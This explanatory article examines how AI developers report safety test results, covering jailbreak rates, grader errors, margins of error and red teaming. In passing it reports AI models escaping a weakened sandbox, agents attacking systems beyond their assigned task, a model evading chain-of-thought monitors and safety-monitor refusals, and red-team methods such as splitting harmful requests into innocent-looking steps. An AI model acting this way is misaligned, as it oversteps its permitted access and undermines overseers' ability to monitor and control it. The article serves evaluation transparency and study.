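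Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent carrying out tasks on a computer, without the additional safeguards the company applies in its products. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with legitimate and dual-use security work and refused malicious requests least often. Both results may have the same cause, because a model that is more willing to do security work will tend to help both defenders and attackers more often. Either result alone would therefore give a misleading impression of the model.

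### Rates, differences and margins of error

OpenAI's table of jailbreak results gives a 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance, for every rate. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber jailbreaks, with an interval from 88.4% to 94.4%, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0%, with an interval from 53.9% to 64.1%. The intervals are far apart, so chance can't plausibly explain the difference on these prompts. Their width suggests that each category has between 350 and 400 prompts, if every prompt counts once.

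OpenAI left out the interval when it reported the result in *Path to Astra*, a post about its preparations for the release. There it says that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, and gives no range for either figure.

Many other results in the card are comparisons, which are easier to judge when OpenAI also gives the counts. To predict how GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model than Astra, would behave inside the company, OpenAI simulated its work on 50,319 coding tasks that employees had given to earlier models. GPT-6 Sol received 42 flags for serious misbehaviour, 36% fewer than the 66 GPT-5.6 Sol received. With counts this small, chance could easily shift the difference by about ten flags. The improvement is probably real, but it could be much smaller or larger than 36%.

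A relative figure can also make a change look bigger or smaller than it is. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports an Anthropic test on 1,829 software vulnerabilities that others had already published. Claude Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled found 81.3%. Mythos 5.2's rate was 8.3 percentage points higher, a relative increase of 10.2%, and it missed 44% fewer vulnerabilities. All three figures are correct, but a reader needs the absolute rates to convert one into another.

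Anthropic sometimes leaves those rates out of its announcements. It said safeguards blocked about 55% fewer requests in early use of Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, but Help Net Security's account doesn't include the number blocked for either version. Many more customers would notice the change if Fable 5.1 had blocked one request in ten than if it had blocked one in ten thousand.

Anthropic ran automated tests of Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. The model faced more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which it could solve only by escaping. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them. The rate was 39% for Mythos 5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5. The 0.2-point gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is within the range of chance. Anthropic also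 found that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models, and acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### Policies and limitations

OpenAI sets out the rules for its models in the Model Spec, and the Astra card adds some detail on younger users. The model should not engage in romantic roleplay with people it believes are under 18, encourage age-restricted challenges, or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. These rules are more specific than the headings in Google's list of content policies, and a parent or school could check an answer against them. The grader must still judge much of this, such as when friendliness becomes emotional reliance.

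OpenAI often states a test's limitations next to its result. One example is a test it devised after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation in July 2026. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, an academic benchmark of hacking skill, and hid a second, easier target in the infrastructure around each one. A well-behaved model should leave that target alone even if it keeps failing at the assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the hidden target 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this result doesn't prove Astra would respect every boundary, because the test covers only two planted services in unusually difficult challenges.

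OpenAI expanded some of these warnings after publication. The card's dated change log shows that on 9 September the company added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. On 22 September it corrected Astra's HealthBench scores, which a misconfigured test had affected. Google's index of cards has one date for each card and no history of changes.

The Astra card also reports an important weakness in its opening pages, where the fifth of seven main points is that monitoring the model by reading its chain of thought has become less reliable. Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when testers instructed it to. OpenAI continued to report declines in its next major card, for GPT-6.2, in November. Mowshowitz quotes its statement that it adjusted how readily the models refuse high-risk requests after seeing "regressions in jailbreak resistance", and credits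 the company for reporting this plainly.

Anthropic's account of Opus 5.5 is similarly useful because it names the subjects on which the model got worse. A company that sells a tool for finding people online can see from the decline on tracking and surveillance that it should add its own checks. The executive summary describes most of these changes only in words such as "slightly lower" or "regressed", so the summary alone doesn't show how much checking the tool would need.

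### Why figures from different cards can't be ranked

The table compares how three developers report their automated safety tests.

| | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, recent Claude models | Google, Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompts** | Difficult cases based on real use; jailbreaks written by attacker models | Standard sets by subject; separate tests for agents | Not stated |
| **Single or multiple turns** | Both | Both | Not stated |
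| **Safeguards** | Off in most tests, on in some | Off in the agent tests for Opus 5.5; both ways in cyber tests for Opus 4.8 | Not stated |
| **Form of results** | Absolute rates and comparisons | Absolute rates and comparisons | Changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| **Margins of error** | For some tests | For some tests | Not stated |
| **Limitations** | Beside individual results, and in the opening summary | Declines named by subject | Short general field; main risks listed elsewhere |
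| **A headline figure** | Refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreaks from a fixed set, safeguards off | Mythos 5.2 went outside a weakened sandbox in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios | No absolute rate for content safety |

The two headline figures clearly measure different things, but a mismatch is harder to spot when two figures have the same name, as with prompt injection. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, a failure rate of 0.21%. In a test with the security company Gray Swan, attackers had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts. Google reported a failure rate of 0.7% for Gemini 4 Argon. That is about three times Astra's figure from OpenAI's own tests and about a twelfth of its figure from the Gray Swan test, so which model seems safer depends on which OpenAI figure a reader uses.

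Repeated attempts explain only part of the difference between OpenAI's two figures. If each attempt had a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker making 15 independent attempts would have a 3% chance of succeeding at least once. Gray Swan found a rate nearly three times as high, although it tested a version of Astra with safeguards on. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the choice of attacks, since Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks selected from its public competitions. Google used a different set again, and the three percentages don't show which set was hardest.

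Developers' content safety policies also differ, so a model could do well under one company's rules and badly under another's with the same answers. Google counts medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus as a violation. OpenAI tests whether the model encourages emotional reliance, and Anthropic tests election integrity and even-handedness on political questions.

Even one company's figures for one model can change between versions of a test. In the main part of the Astra card, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a safety monitor's refusal in 5% of runs. In an appendix published 19 days later, the rate for the same model is 7.3%, because OpenAI had slightly updated the test. OpenAI also reran Astra on the new version, so the appendix compares the two models fairly. But a reader who took one model's rate from the main part and the other's from the appendix would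 be comparing results from different versions of the test. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with its latest ones, because policies, graders and prompts keep changing.

OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* is a web page that collects results from four kinds of test: disallowed content, jailbreaks, hallucinations, and whether a model gives the right priority to conflicting instructions from different sources. The results also appear in the system cards. Having them in one place makes it easier to compare OpenAI's models with one another, provided that the company ran them on the same version of each test. Readers can't use the page to compare them with Claude or Gemini. That would require running all the models on the same prompts with the same grader, and deciding whether to compare the models alone or the products that people use.

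### xAI, Meta and open-weight developers

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) surveyed a wider range of developers in two stages, first reviewing documents on five leading models. It found that OpenAI's GPT-5 card had the most extensive material on safety evaluation. xAI's documents for Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals, resistance to attacks and dual-use risks. Meta's documents for Llama 4, whose weights anyone can download, covered safeguards and critical risks alongside subjects such as the model's environmental footprint and how to compress it. These findings describe what each company wrote about in 2025 and don't establish how good the tests were.

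The researchers checked whether 100 cards on Hugging Face covered each of 11 subjects in detail, only mentioned it or left it out. About 65% of the cards had something on safety evaluation, about 60% on bias and fairness, and about 20% on interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. The researchers highlight that safety-critical categories "often fall below 50%", but of these three only interpretability does. The more serious finding is that cards that mentioned safety evaluation often did so superficially. The researchers also found 947 different section names, including 97 for information on how to use a model, so even readers who know what to look for may have trouble finding it.

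The second stage scored the documentation for 50 models. Software searched the web for documentation on each item in a list, and three language models judged by majority vote how complete it was. The whole exercise cost less than three dollars. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored around 80%, and most developers scored below 60%. Documentation on deception lost the most points, 148 out of a possible 200 across the 50 models, followed by hallucinations with 124 and child safety with 116.

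The method scores how fully developers describe their testing, regardless of the results. A developer that reports a high violation rate in detail scores higher than one that barely mentions a low rate. That is reasonable for a measure of transparency, but xAI's high score is no evidence that Grok is safe. The weights are also debatable, since jailbreak tests count for 4% of the total and red teaming results for only 1%. The paper's list of items is also inconsistent, with 23 in the text and 36 in the table.

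*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* used a larger sample, the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Its researchers searched the cards for safety keywords based on work by NIST, the US standards agency. Nearly all the models had a card, and 75.2% had some safety-specific content. Only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy. The 75.2% is higher than the Atlas's 65%, but a keyword search is a weak test because a card can pass with only a general warning.

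How much a card said about safety depended mainly on the developer. Cards for Meta's and Google's open models contained more safety keywords, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained fewer. Popularity explained less than 1% of the variation. Models from DeepSeek and Mistral, and OpenAI's open-weight models, were among both the sparsely and the extensively documented. Developers don't seem to document more because a model is widely downloaded, so a company choosing a popular model can't assume that others have already looked into its safety record.

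Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, but neither their cards nor their licences refer to it. The researchers did not count the policy because someone who downloads a model and reads its card would never learn of it. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, so counting it would have nearly doubled the share of models with a usage policy.

The lack of detail matters more for open-weight models than for Astra or Claude. When OpenAI tests Astra without safeguards, it tests a version the public can't use. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets it without the developer's classifiers or monitoring, and can retrain it to refuse less. A test of the model alone is therefore the closest thing to a test of what people will use, and the card may be the only place they can find the result. The researchers propose a standard "safety card" that gives the model's origins, safety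 training and safety test results. They include origins because developers often train a model on another model's output, and the new model may pick up the other's refusal behavior without anyone downstream knowing.

### Is a longer card a better one?

A card's length is a poor guide to how much it discloses about testing. OpenAI's table of jailbreak results takes up less than a page, but with a few sentences of explanation it shows who wrote the prompts, that the safeguards were off, what share each model refused and how uncertain that share is. Google could have given the same details about its content safety tests without making its eight-page Gemini 3 Pro card much longer. OpenAI did not describe the graders for its Production Benchmarks, even though it had room to do so in a very long card.

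Ordinary safety results can also be hard to find in long cards, among more specialised material. The PDF of OpenAI's Astra card has about six pages on harmful content and about fifty on alignment and monitoring. In the Mythos Preview card, the standard tests on subjects such as self-harm are in an appendix that starts on page 218, so a school that wants to know how Claude answers an unhappy teenager is unlikely to reach them.

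Even specialists skip much of a long card. Mowshowitz, who reviews each major one, writes that he tries to leave out the many things that have to be there "in case something goes wrong" but look exactly as one would expect. More numbers also don't necessarily make a judgement easier to follow. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, his review of Anthropic's latest card, he agrees that the model falls short of the company's higher threshold for biological weapons, but complains that he can't tell what result would have crossed it.

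There is a reasonable case for short cards. Mitchell and colleagues wanted cards to be one to two pages because buyers and people affected by the model were supposed to read them. In a short card, the developer has to decide what matters most, and a reader can compare it with the previous one in a few minutes. It is also easier to keep up to date, which is important when a company releases a new model every month or two.

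OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a separate web page with the seven main points about Astra, comes close to this. It includes the bad news about monitoring, and anyone can read it in five minutes. However, it leaves out caveats. OpenAI says there that Astra is "better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation. The full card adds a sentence about the limits of this evidence, including the model's awareness of being tested. The web page lacks that sentence, perhaps because OpenAI added it to the card later and didn't update the summary.

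A short card would avoid this by keeping each figure with its conditions and leaving the supporting detail to a longer document. Researchers and regulators would still need the longer document to check whether a test supports the claim. Other readers would be much less likely to misunderstand "91.5% of cyber jailbreaks written to defeat earlier models, with safeguards off" than "91.5%" alone, and the conditions add only a few words.

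## How does an automated safety evaluation produce its score?

A developer makes choices at every step of an automated evaluation, and a different choice at any step can change the score even if the model stays the same. The developer assembles prompts, collects the model's answers, has an automated grader check each answer against the policy, and divides the number of flagged answers by the total to get a violation rate. For its Gemini cards, Google then subtracts the earlier model's rate.

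### From prompts to a percentage

Google's guide for outside developers divides adversarial queries into explicit ones, which ask outright for something the policy forbids, and implicit ones, which make a violation likely without asking for it. An implicit query might use polite wording, deliberate typos or a cover story. Google warns that models and safeguards miss implicit queries more often, so the mix of the two types in a test set affects the score. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of explicit prompts and 10% of implicit ones. Its violation rate would be 2.8% on a set with four explicit prompts for every implicit one, and 5.5% on an even mix.

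The age of the test set also affects the score. Prompts that have leaked into the training data can make a model look safer than it is. Google notes that very capable models score close to 99% on some public benchmarks. If a developer then writes harder prompts, or has another model search for them, violation rates rise even though no model has become less safe.

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next. Testers decide how many answers to collect for each prompt and whether one bad answer is enough to count as a failure. They also choose the instructions that come before the prompt, how long the model may reason, and whether product filters are on. Google cautions that even a public benchmark can give different results depending on its setup.

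The automated grader usually receives the prompt, the answer and a written version of the policy. Google used a similar method for HelpBench, a 2026 benchmark of advice on everyday cybersecurity. Experts wrote a scoring guide for each of 450 questions, with points for good advice and for avoiding mistakes, and an automated grader scored the answers. Google published both the questions and the grading method. The Gemini cards contain nothing comparable for the content safety tests.

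Some graders give a severity score instead of a yes or no, so researchers have to choose a threshold, the score at which an answer counts as a violation. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of mental health conversations, counts a severity of 2 or more as harmful and attributes the grader's false alarms to answers near that threshold. Researchers can also fit the threshold to human judgement. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which tests whether AI assistants understand why a request is dangerous, compared thresholds with the labels that three people gave to 225 answers. This is a sensible method, but a grader tuned on those answers will probably agree with people a little less often on new ones.

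### Reading the two Gemini tables

The table below combines the content safety results from two Google DeepMind model cards, one comparing Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro.

| Test | Gemini 3 Pro against 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro against 3 Pro | Better direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-text safety | −10.4% | +0.10% (non-egregious) | Lower |
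| Multilingual safety | +0.2% (non-egregious) | +0.11% (non-egregious) | Lower |
| Image-to-text safety | +3.1% (non-egregious) | −0.33% | Lower |
| Tone of refusals | +7.9% | +0.02% | Higher |
| Unjustified refusals | +3.7% (non-egregious) | −0.08% | Lower |

Neither card includes the last column. Google describes the figures as an "absolute percentage increase or decrease in performance", so a reader could easily mistake −10.4%, the largest improvement in the table, for a regression. Google marks improvements in green and regressions in red, but the colours are lost when someone copies the figures into a spreadsheet, and some readers can't tell red from green.

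The wording suggests which direction is better. "Non-egregious" appears only beside pluses, which makes sense if a plus means more violations, and a footnote explains that a plus in the tone row is an improvement. Google made the direction clearer in later cards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* switched to blue and orange, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) then added the labels "lower is better" for the safety and refusal rows and "higher is better" for tone. The 3.6 Flash card also states that the figures are percentage points. The rows have kept the same names and descriptions, so the labels almost certainly apply to the older tables too.

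On this reading, Gemini 3 Pro broke the policies much less often than 2.5 Pro on text prompts, about as often across languages, and more often on prompts with images. It also refused more requests that it should have answered. Google says the model "outperforms Gemini 2.5 Pro across both safety and tone". That is fair if text matters most, but a company that uses the model to answer questions about customers' photographs should care more about the image result.

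Google uses nearly the same sentence about Gemini 3.1 Pro, with much less evidence for it. Two of the three safety results got slightly worse, and the unweighted average of all three improved by 0.04 points. In the same paragraph, Google more accurately describes the results as "consistent with" those for Gemini 3 Pro.

In later cards for its smaller Flash models, Google described gains and losses of similar size differently. Gemini 3.6 Flash's violation rate on text prompts fell by 1.35 points, and Google wrote that the model "outperforms" its predecessor on content safety. When the rate rose by 1.17 points in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), Google wrote that the new model "performs similarly". Google also counted 3.6 Flash's 5.45-point fall on multilingual prompts as outperforming. When Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reported a 5.4-point rise on the same kind of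 test, Google wrote that safety had "regressed slightly".

### What a difference leaves out

Without the absolute rates, a reader can't tell whether a rise of 0.10 percentage points is a 50% increase on a rate of 0.2% or a negligible increase on a rate of 20%.

Because a rate can't be lower than zero, the difference between two models' rates gives a minimum for the higher one. If Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 10.4 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro's, the grader must have flagged at least 10.4% of the older model's answers on that test. As with OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, the rate in ordinary use was probably far lower. By the same reasoning, Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate on multilingual prompts is at least 5.4%. The upper limits are too high to be useful.

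The multilingual row combines languages as well as policies. If the test weighted ten languages equally, a 5.4-point rise could mean that the model became slightly worse in all of them or 54 points worse in one.

Google, like OpenAI, warns that results from different model cards are not directly comparable, because it keeps updating the prompts and refining the graders. Differences from successive cards therefore can't reliably be added up. Gemini 3 Pro was 3.1 points worse than 2.5 Pro on image prompts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was 0.33 points better than 3 Pro, but this doesn't establish that 3.1 Pro is about 2.8 points worse than 2.5 Pro.

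The problem is easy to see in symbols. Let *r*ₐ be a model's violation rate on the test used for the Gemini 3 Pro card, and *r*ᵦ its rate on the test used for the 3.1 Pro card. The two published differences add up to

*r*ₐ(3 Pro) − *r*ₐ(2.5 Pro) + *r*ᵦ(3.1 Pro) − *r*ᵦ(3 Pro).

The two rates for Gemini 3 Pro cancel out only if they are equal, and Google publishes neither. 3.1 Pro's gain on images was much smaller than 3 Pro's loss, so it is reasonable to guess, though not to conclude, that 3.1 Pro did not recover most of that loss.

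The gap matters more when releases are frequent. The three Flash cards from July to September 2026 report multilingual changes of −5.45, −0.48 and +5.4 points, which add up to roughly no change since Gemini 3.5 Flash. A customer upgrading directly from that model can't tell from the cards whether that total is right. A model family could also get slightly worse with every release, each time by an amount that Google describes as similar performance. Google could make such a decline visible by running one old model on each new version of the test and publishing its rate.

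### How grader errors distort a low rate

Every grader makes some mistakes, and they matter most when violations are rare. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the formula for their effect on a reported rate. Let *θ* be the true violation rate, *q*₁ the share of violations that the grader catches, and *q*₀ the share of safe answers that it correctly passes. The reported rate *p* will on average be

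*p* = *θq*₁ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*₀).

Take an invented model that breaks the policy in 0.5% of its answers, and a grader that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of safe answers. For 10,000 answers, the expected counts are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful answers** | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| **Safe answers** | about 100 | about 9,850 | 9,950 |
| **All answers** | about 145 | about 9,855 | 10,000 |

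The reported rate is about 1.45%, nearly three times the true rate, and about 69% of the flags are false. The grader is right about 99% of the time, but there are so many more safe answers than unsafe ones that its false flags outnumber its correct ones.

If the grader makes the same kinds of error on both models, most of the distortion cancels out in the difference between their scores. The reported difference is the true difference multiplied by *q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1, which is 0.89 in this example. Google's differences may therefore be more accurate than the absolute rates would have been.

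The errors don't cancel, however, if the grader's error rate differs between the two models. Suppose the newer model mentions dangers more often when it explains a refusal, and this raises the share of safe answers that the grader wrongly flags from 1.0% to 1.1%. The reported violation rate then rises by 0.10 points, even though the newer model gives no more harmful answers than the older one. Google reports a change of the same size for Gemini 3.1 Pro on text prompts.

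### How well graders agree with people

Researchers usually check a grader by having people label a sample of the same answers, and the two often agree on around 90% of them. In *Safety for Whom?*, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 matched the majority of three people on 93.8% of answers when judging whether an answer was unsafe. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), which tests models that handle sound and video, compared the majority verdict of five graders with that of three people on 500 answers. The two majorities agreed on whether the content was harmful for 89.6% of answers, a lower rate than for whether the model had understood the request or whether it had refused.

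Percentage agreement can be misleading because two raters will often agree by chance if most answers belong to one class. Researchers therefore also report Cohen's kappa, (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *a* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *MHSafeEval*, the grader agreed with two mental health experts on 78% to 87% of answers, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. Such a gap can easily arise when most answers are harmful. For example, if the grader and an expert each called 85% of the answers harmful, they would agree on 74.5% by chance, so an agreement of 83% would give a kappa of 0.33.

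A developer's tests can have the opposite imbalance, with far fewer violations than acceptable answers. A program that never flagged anything would agree with people on 99.5% of answers from the invented model above.

Some of the disagreement between graders and people comes from the policies rather than the graders. In *Omni-SafetyBench*, kappa was 0.78 between graders and people and 0.84 among the people. For *Chain of Risk* (2026), three people and two graders made by Anthropic and Google rated 80 examples from reasoning models. Kappa between graders and people was 0.71 for the models' reasoning and 0.74 for their final answers, and the graders agreed with people at least as well as the people agreed with one another. The sample is small, but the result suggests that replacing the grader with a single human rater wouldn't necessarily make a score more reliable.

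Whether a grader mostly flags safe answers or mostly misses unsafe ones varies from study to study. For *SARSteer* (2025), a method of making audio models safer, people who didn't know the grader's verdicts labelled 500 answers. The grader had wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe answers and missed 3 of 186 unsafe ones. The researchers explain that the grader reacted to an answer's topic even when the content was harmless. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts checked 270 answers and found about 10 false alarms and 26 missed violations, which involved subtle harm.

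That study reports the grader's miss rate as 9.6%, which is 26 out of all 270 answers. The share of violations missed is more useful, and it is about 13%, because the study's other results imply that about 195 of the answers were violations.

A grader that does well in such studies could still do badly on a test with few violations. The *SARSteer* grader agreed with people on 90.8% of answers, but it wrongly flagged 13.7% of the safe ones. If it wrongly flagged the same share of the invented model's safe answers, it would report a violation rate of about 14% instead of 0.5%, and about 97% of its flags would be false. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for a developer's test, because the study's sample came from attacks on audio models and a grader may have less trouble with plain refusals. None of these studies tested Google's autoraters.

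A grader may work better in English than in other languages. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) offers some evidence that a grader can be reliable outside English. Two native speakers per language checked the grader's verdicts, and agreement (kappa) on safe versus unsafe was 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi, but lower on a finer scale. Google doesn't name the languages in its multilingual test, so readers can't tell whether such evidence covers them.

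Developers can correct a reported rate if they know how often the grader is wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring the grader's errors on a sample that people have labelled, and then estimating the true rate as

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1)/(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

For the invented model, this gives (0.01445 + 0.99 − 1)/0.89, or the correct rate of 0.5%. But at such low rates, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the grader's measured pass rate for safe answers. If the grader had passed 98.5% of the safe answers in the labelled sample instead of 99%, the estimated violation rate would be negative. An error of that size is likely with only 200 labelled safe answers, because the standard error of the measured pass rate is about 0.7 percentage points.

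Finding enough violations to measure the miss rate is also hard, since a random sample of 200 answers would contain about one. Published simulations often cover easier cases. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), for example, simulated true rates from 10% to 90%. A developer whose model has a violation rate below 1% would need a much larger labelled sample, or one that deliberately includes more harmful answers.

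### Which changes could be chance

Even with a perfect grader, the score would be uncertain because it depends on which prompts are chosen and because the model's answers vary randomly. If two models each answer *n* independent prompts and both have a reported rate of *p*, the standard error of the difference between them is √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With the invented rate of 1.45% and 10,000 prompts per model, the standard error is about 0.17 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a difference of up to about 0.33 points in either direction 95% of the time.

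On those assumptions, the changes of +0.10 and +0.11 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro are well within the range expected from chance, and the image result of −0.33 is at its edge. A test would need about 110,000 prompts per model for a difference of 0.10 points to fall outside that range.

Google probably gives both models the same prompts, which makes the comparison more precise. A prompt that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other, and this shared variation cancels out when the scores are compared. If 100 of each model's roughly 145 flags were on the same prompts, the standard error of the difference would fall to about 0.09 points, and a change of 0.10 points could still easily be due to chance.

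Google doesn't publish the number of prompts, so readers can't do this calculation for the real tests, but they can roughly estimate the minimum number of answers. If every answer either passes or fails, one answer changes the rate by 100/*n* points, so a difference of 0.10 points is possible only with about a thousand answers or more. The earlier Gemini 3 Pro test may have been a different size. If it used 500 prompts and the rates were near 10%, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.9 points. In that case, the model's 3.1-point rise on images could be due to chance, but its 10.4-point improvement on text would be too large for chance to explain.

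Ten thousand prompts generated from a hundred templates also provide less evidence than ten thousand unrelated ones, because a model that fails on one version of a template will probably fail on the others. A good confidence interval would account for this. Google gives no intervals for these tests, although it says it expects "variation" in the results.

### What reviewing the flagged answers can show

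Google responds to this variation by manually reviewing flagged answers. It concludes that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious, which is quite plausible. In the worked example, 69% of flags are false even though the grader is accurate, and some of the remaining 31% would be minor violations. The review also adds a human judgement of how bad the failures were, which the table lacks.

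Google doesn't say how many of the flags were false positives and how many were violations that weren't egregious. A high share of false positives would suggest a problem with the grader, while a high share of minor violations would suggest a problem with the model. Google was more specific in 2025 about Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash by 4.1% on text prompts and 9.6% on image prompts. According to Liberal.gr's *Το νέο μοντέλο AI της Google εμφανίζει χαμηλότερες επιδόσεις στην ασφάλεια*, a Greek account of TechCrunch's reporting, Google blamed false positives for part of the decline but admitted that the model sometimes produced content that broke the rules when users explicitly asked for it.

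Google has since repeated its statement about the review word for word in the cards for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, whether the largest loss in a safety row was 0.11 points or 5.4. The reviewers may well have reached the same conclusion each time, but the sentence could also be template wording.

Google also reports the review's conclusions only for losses, though false positives could affect gains just as easily. Some of Gemini 3 Pro's 10.4-point improvement may have come from the grader wrongly flagging more of 2.5 Pro's answers than of the new model's. A fair check would review the flagged answers from both models and publish the rates with false positives removed.

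Even that would not reveal the violations that the grader missed, which in the example are five of the roughly 9,855 answers that nobody reviewed. The missed violations may also be more worrying than the caught ones, since *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reports that experts found its grader overlooked subtle harm.

To find harmful answers that a grader missed, people have to read answers it passed. For *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), two researchers labelled 100 answers that a grader had flagged and 100 that it had not, without seeing its verdicts or which model had written each answer. The grader agreed with them on 93% of the answers, the highest of the four graders compared, but on balance it underreported harm.

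The same method is less efficient when violations are rare. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged answers from the worked example would most likely contain no missed violations, though finding none would make it unlikely that the grader had missed more than about 30 in the whole set. Developers could improve their chances of finding missed violations by running a second grader of a different design and having people read the answers on which the two disagree. This would still miss harmful answers that both graders pass, so it works best alongside a random sample.

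## How is human red teaming done, and how do cards report it?

A human red teamer reads each answer before deciding what to try next. This helps testers find failures that nobody anticipated, but makes their results hard to quantify. Google summarises all the human red teaming of Gemini 3.1 Pro in one paragraph of the model card, and xAI's card for Grok 4.20 mentions outside red teamers without reporting anything they found.

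### From recruiting testers to retesting

The developer starts by finding testers with the right knowledge. Only someone trained in virology can tell whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work, though a persistent amateur can find out whether it will write a racist joke. SecureBio, a non-profit, had its own virology experts question the model for the manual part of its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, brought together specialists in biosecurity and in attacking AI systems to test OpenAI's safeguards.

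The developer and testers then agree on which harms to look for and in which version of the model. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), outside testers probed the boundary between requests Grok should refuse and those it should answer, mainly on catastrophic risks. Testers may choose their own methods. The Future of Life Institute describes an arrangement, referring to Google's critical capability levels, in which outside organisations' methods ranged from manual red teaming to automated tests.

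Access limits what testers can find. In a chat window, they see what a customer sees. Through a programming interface, they can also write the model's background instructions and send many more prompts, up to the developer's quota. OpenAI gave AISI much deeper access to test its protections against biological misuse. AISI received unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, "helpful-only" models with some guardrails removed, and OpenAI's internal policy guidance. OpenAI also switched off some protections so that AISI could test the others separately. When every layer is active, a tester may not know which one stopped an attack, and a strong layer can hide a weak one.

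*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues) argues that developers should report tests both with and without safeguards, and says that most report only one kind. In its case study, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had dangerous capabilities and also complied with many harmful requests, which is more worrying than either finding alone.

During an attack, a tester might ask for something directly and get a refusal, then ask for it as part of a story, then split it into steps that each look harmless. If the third approach works, the tester tries it on other subjects to see how far the weakness extends. Testers can do this faster when they have better information about the system. For example, AISI had access to the chain of thought of OpenAI's safety monitors, which could help testers see why a monitor let a request through and decide what to try next.

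Someone must then judge how serious each failure is. A model that gives useless instructions for a weapon breaks the policy but does much less harm than one that gives correct instructions. In the arrangement the Future of Life Institute describes, outside testers gave their analyses and raw data to the developer's own experts, who rated the severity and wrote the reports. The developer's staff may know its thresholds best, but the public then sees the outside findings with the developer's severity ratings attached.

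Finally, the testers report to the developer, which fixes what it can and ideally lets them test again. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It tested whether the model would help someone evade the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. With OpenAI's separate biology classifiers switched off, the model refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier pre-release models refused all of them. In some cases it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, but an attacker could have applied the same advice to the original sequence.

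OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the weakness would have mattered mainly if an attacker got past the classifiers or OpenAI switched them off for a trusted customer who then misused the model.

SecureBio could report a percentage because it found this weakness with a benchmark. The retest used the same benchmark, so it shows that OpenAI fixed the failure SecureBio reported. Testers would need new attacks to find out whether the fix also covers related requests.

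### Why red teaming doesn't produce a failure rate

A violation rate requires a set of prompts that doesn't depend on the model's answers. Red teamers instead choose prompts that seem likely to work, and once they find a weakness they often try variations on it. If 10 of a tester's 200 attempts succeed, 5% isn't a useful failure rate, because the tester could have raised it by repeating the successful trick or lowered it by trying less promising ideas. The useful output of red teaming is a list of ways the model can fail and an account of how hard the testers looked.

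The length of the list depends heavily on effort. Suppose that a model has *K* weaknesses, and that in each hour of work testers have an independent probability *p* of finding any given one. After *h* hours they will on average have found

*K*(1 − (1 − *p*)ʰ)

of them. With 20 weaknesses and a 2% chance per hour, they will find about 4 in 10 hours and about 17 in 100 hours. The model is equally unsafe in both cases.

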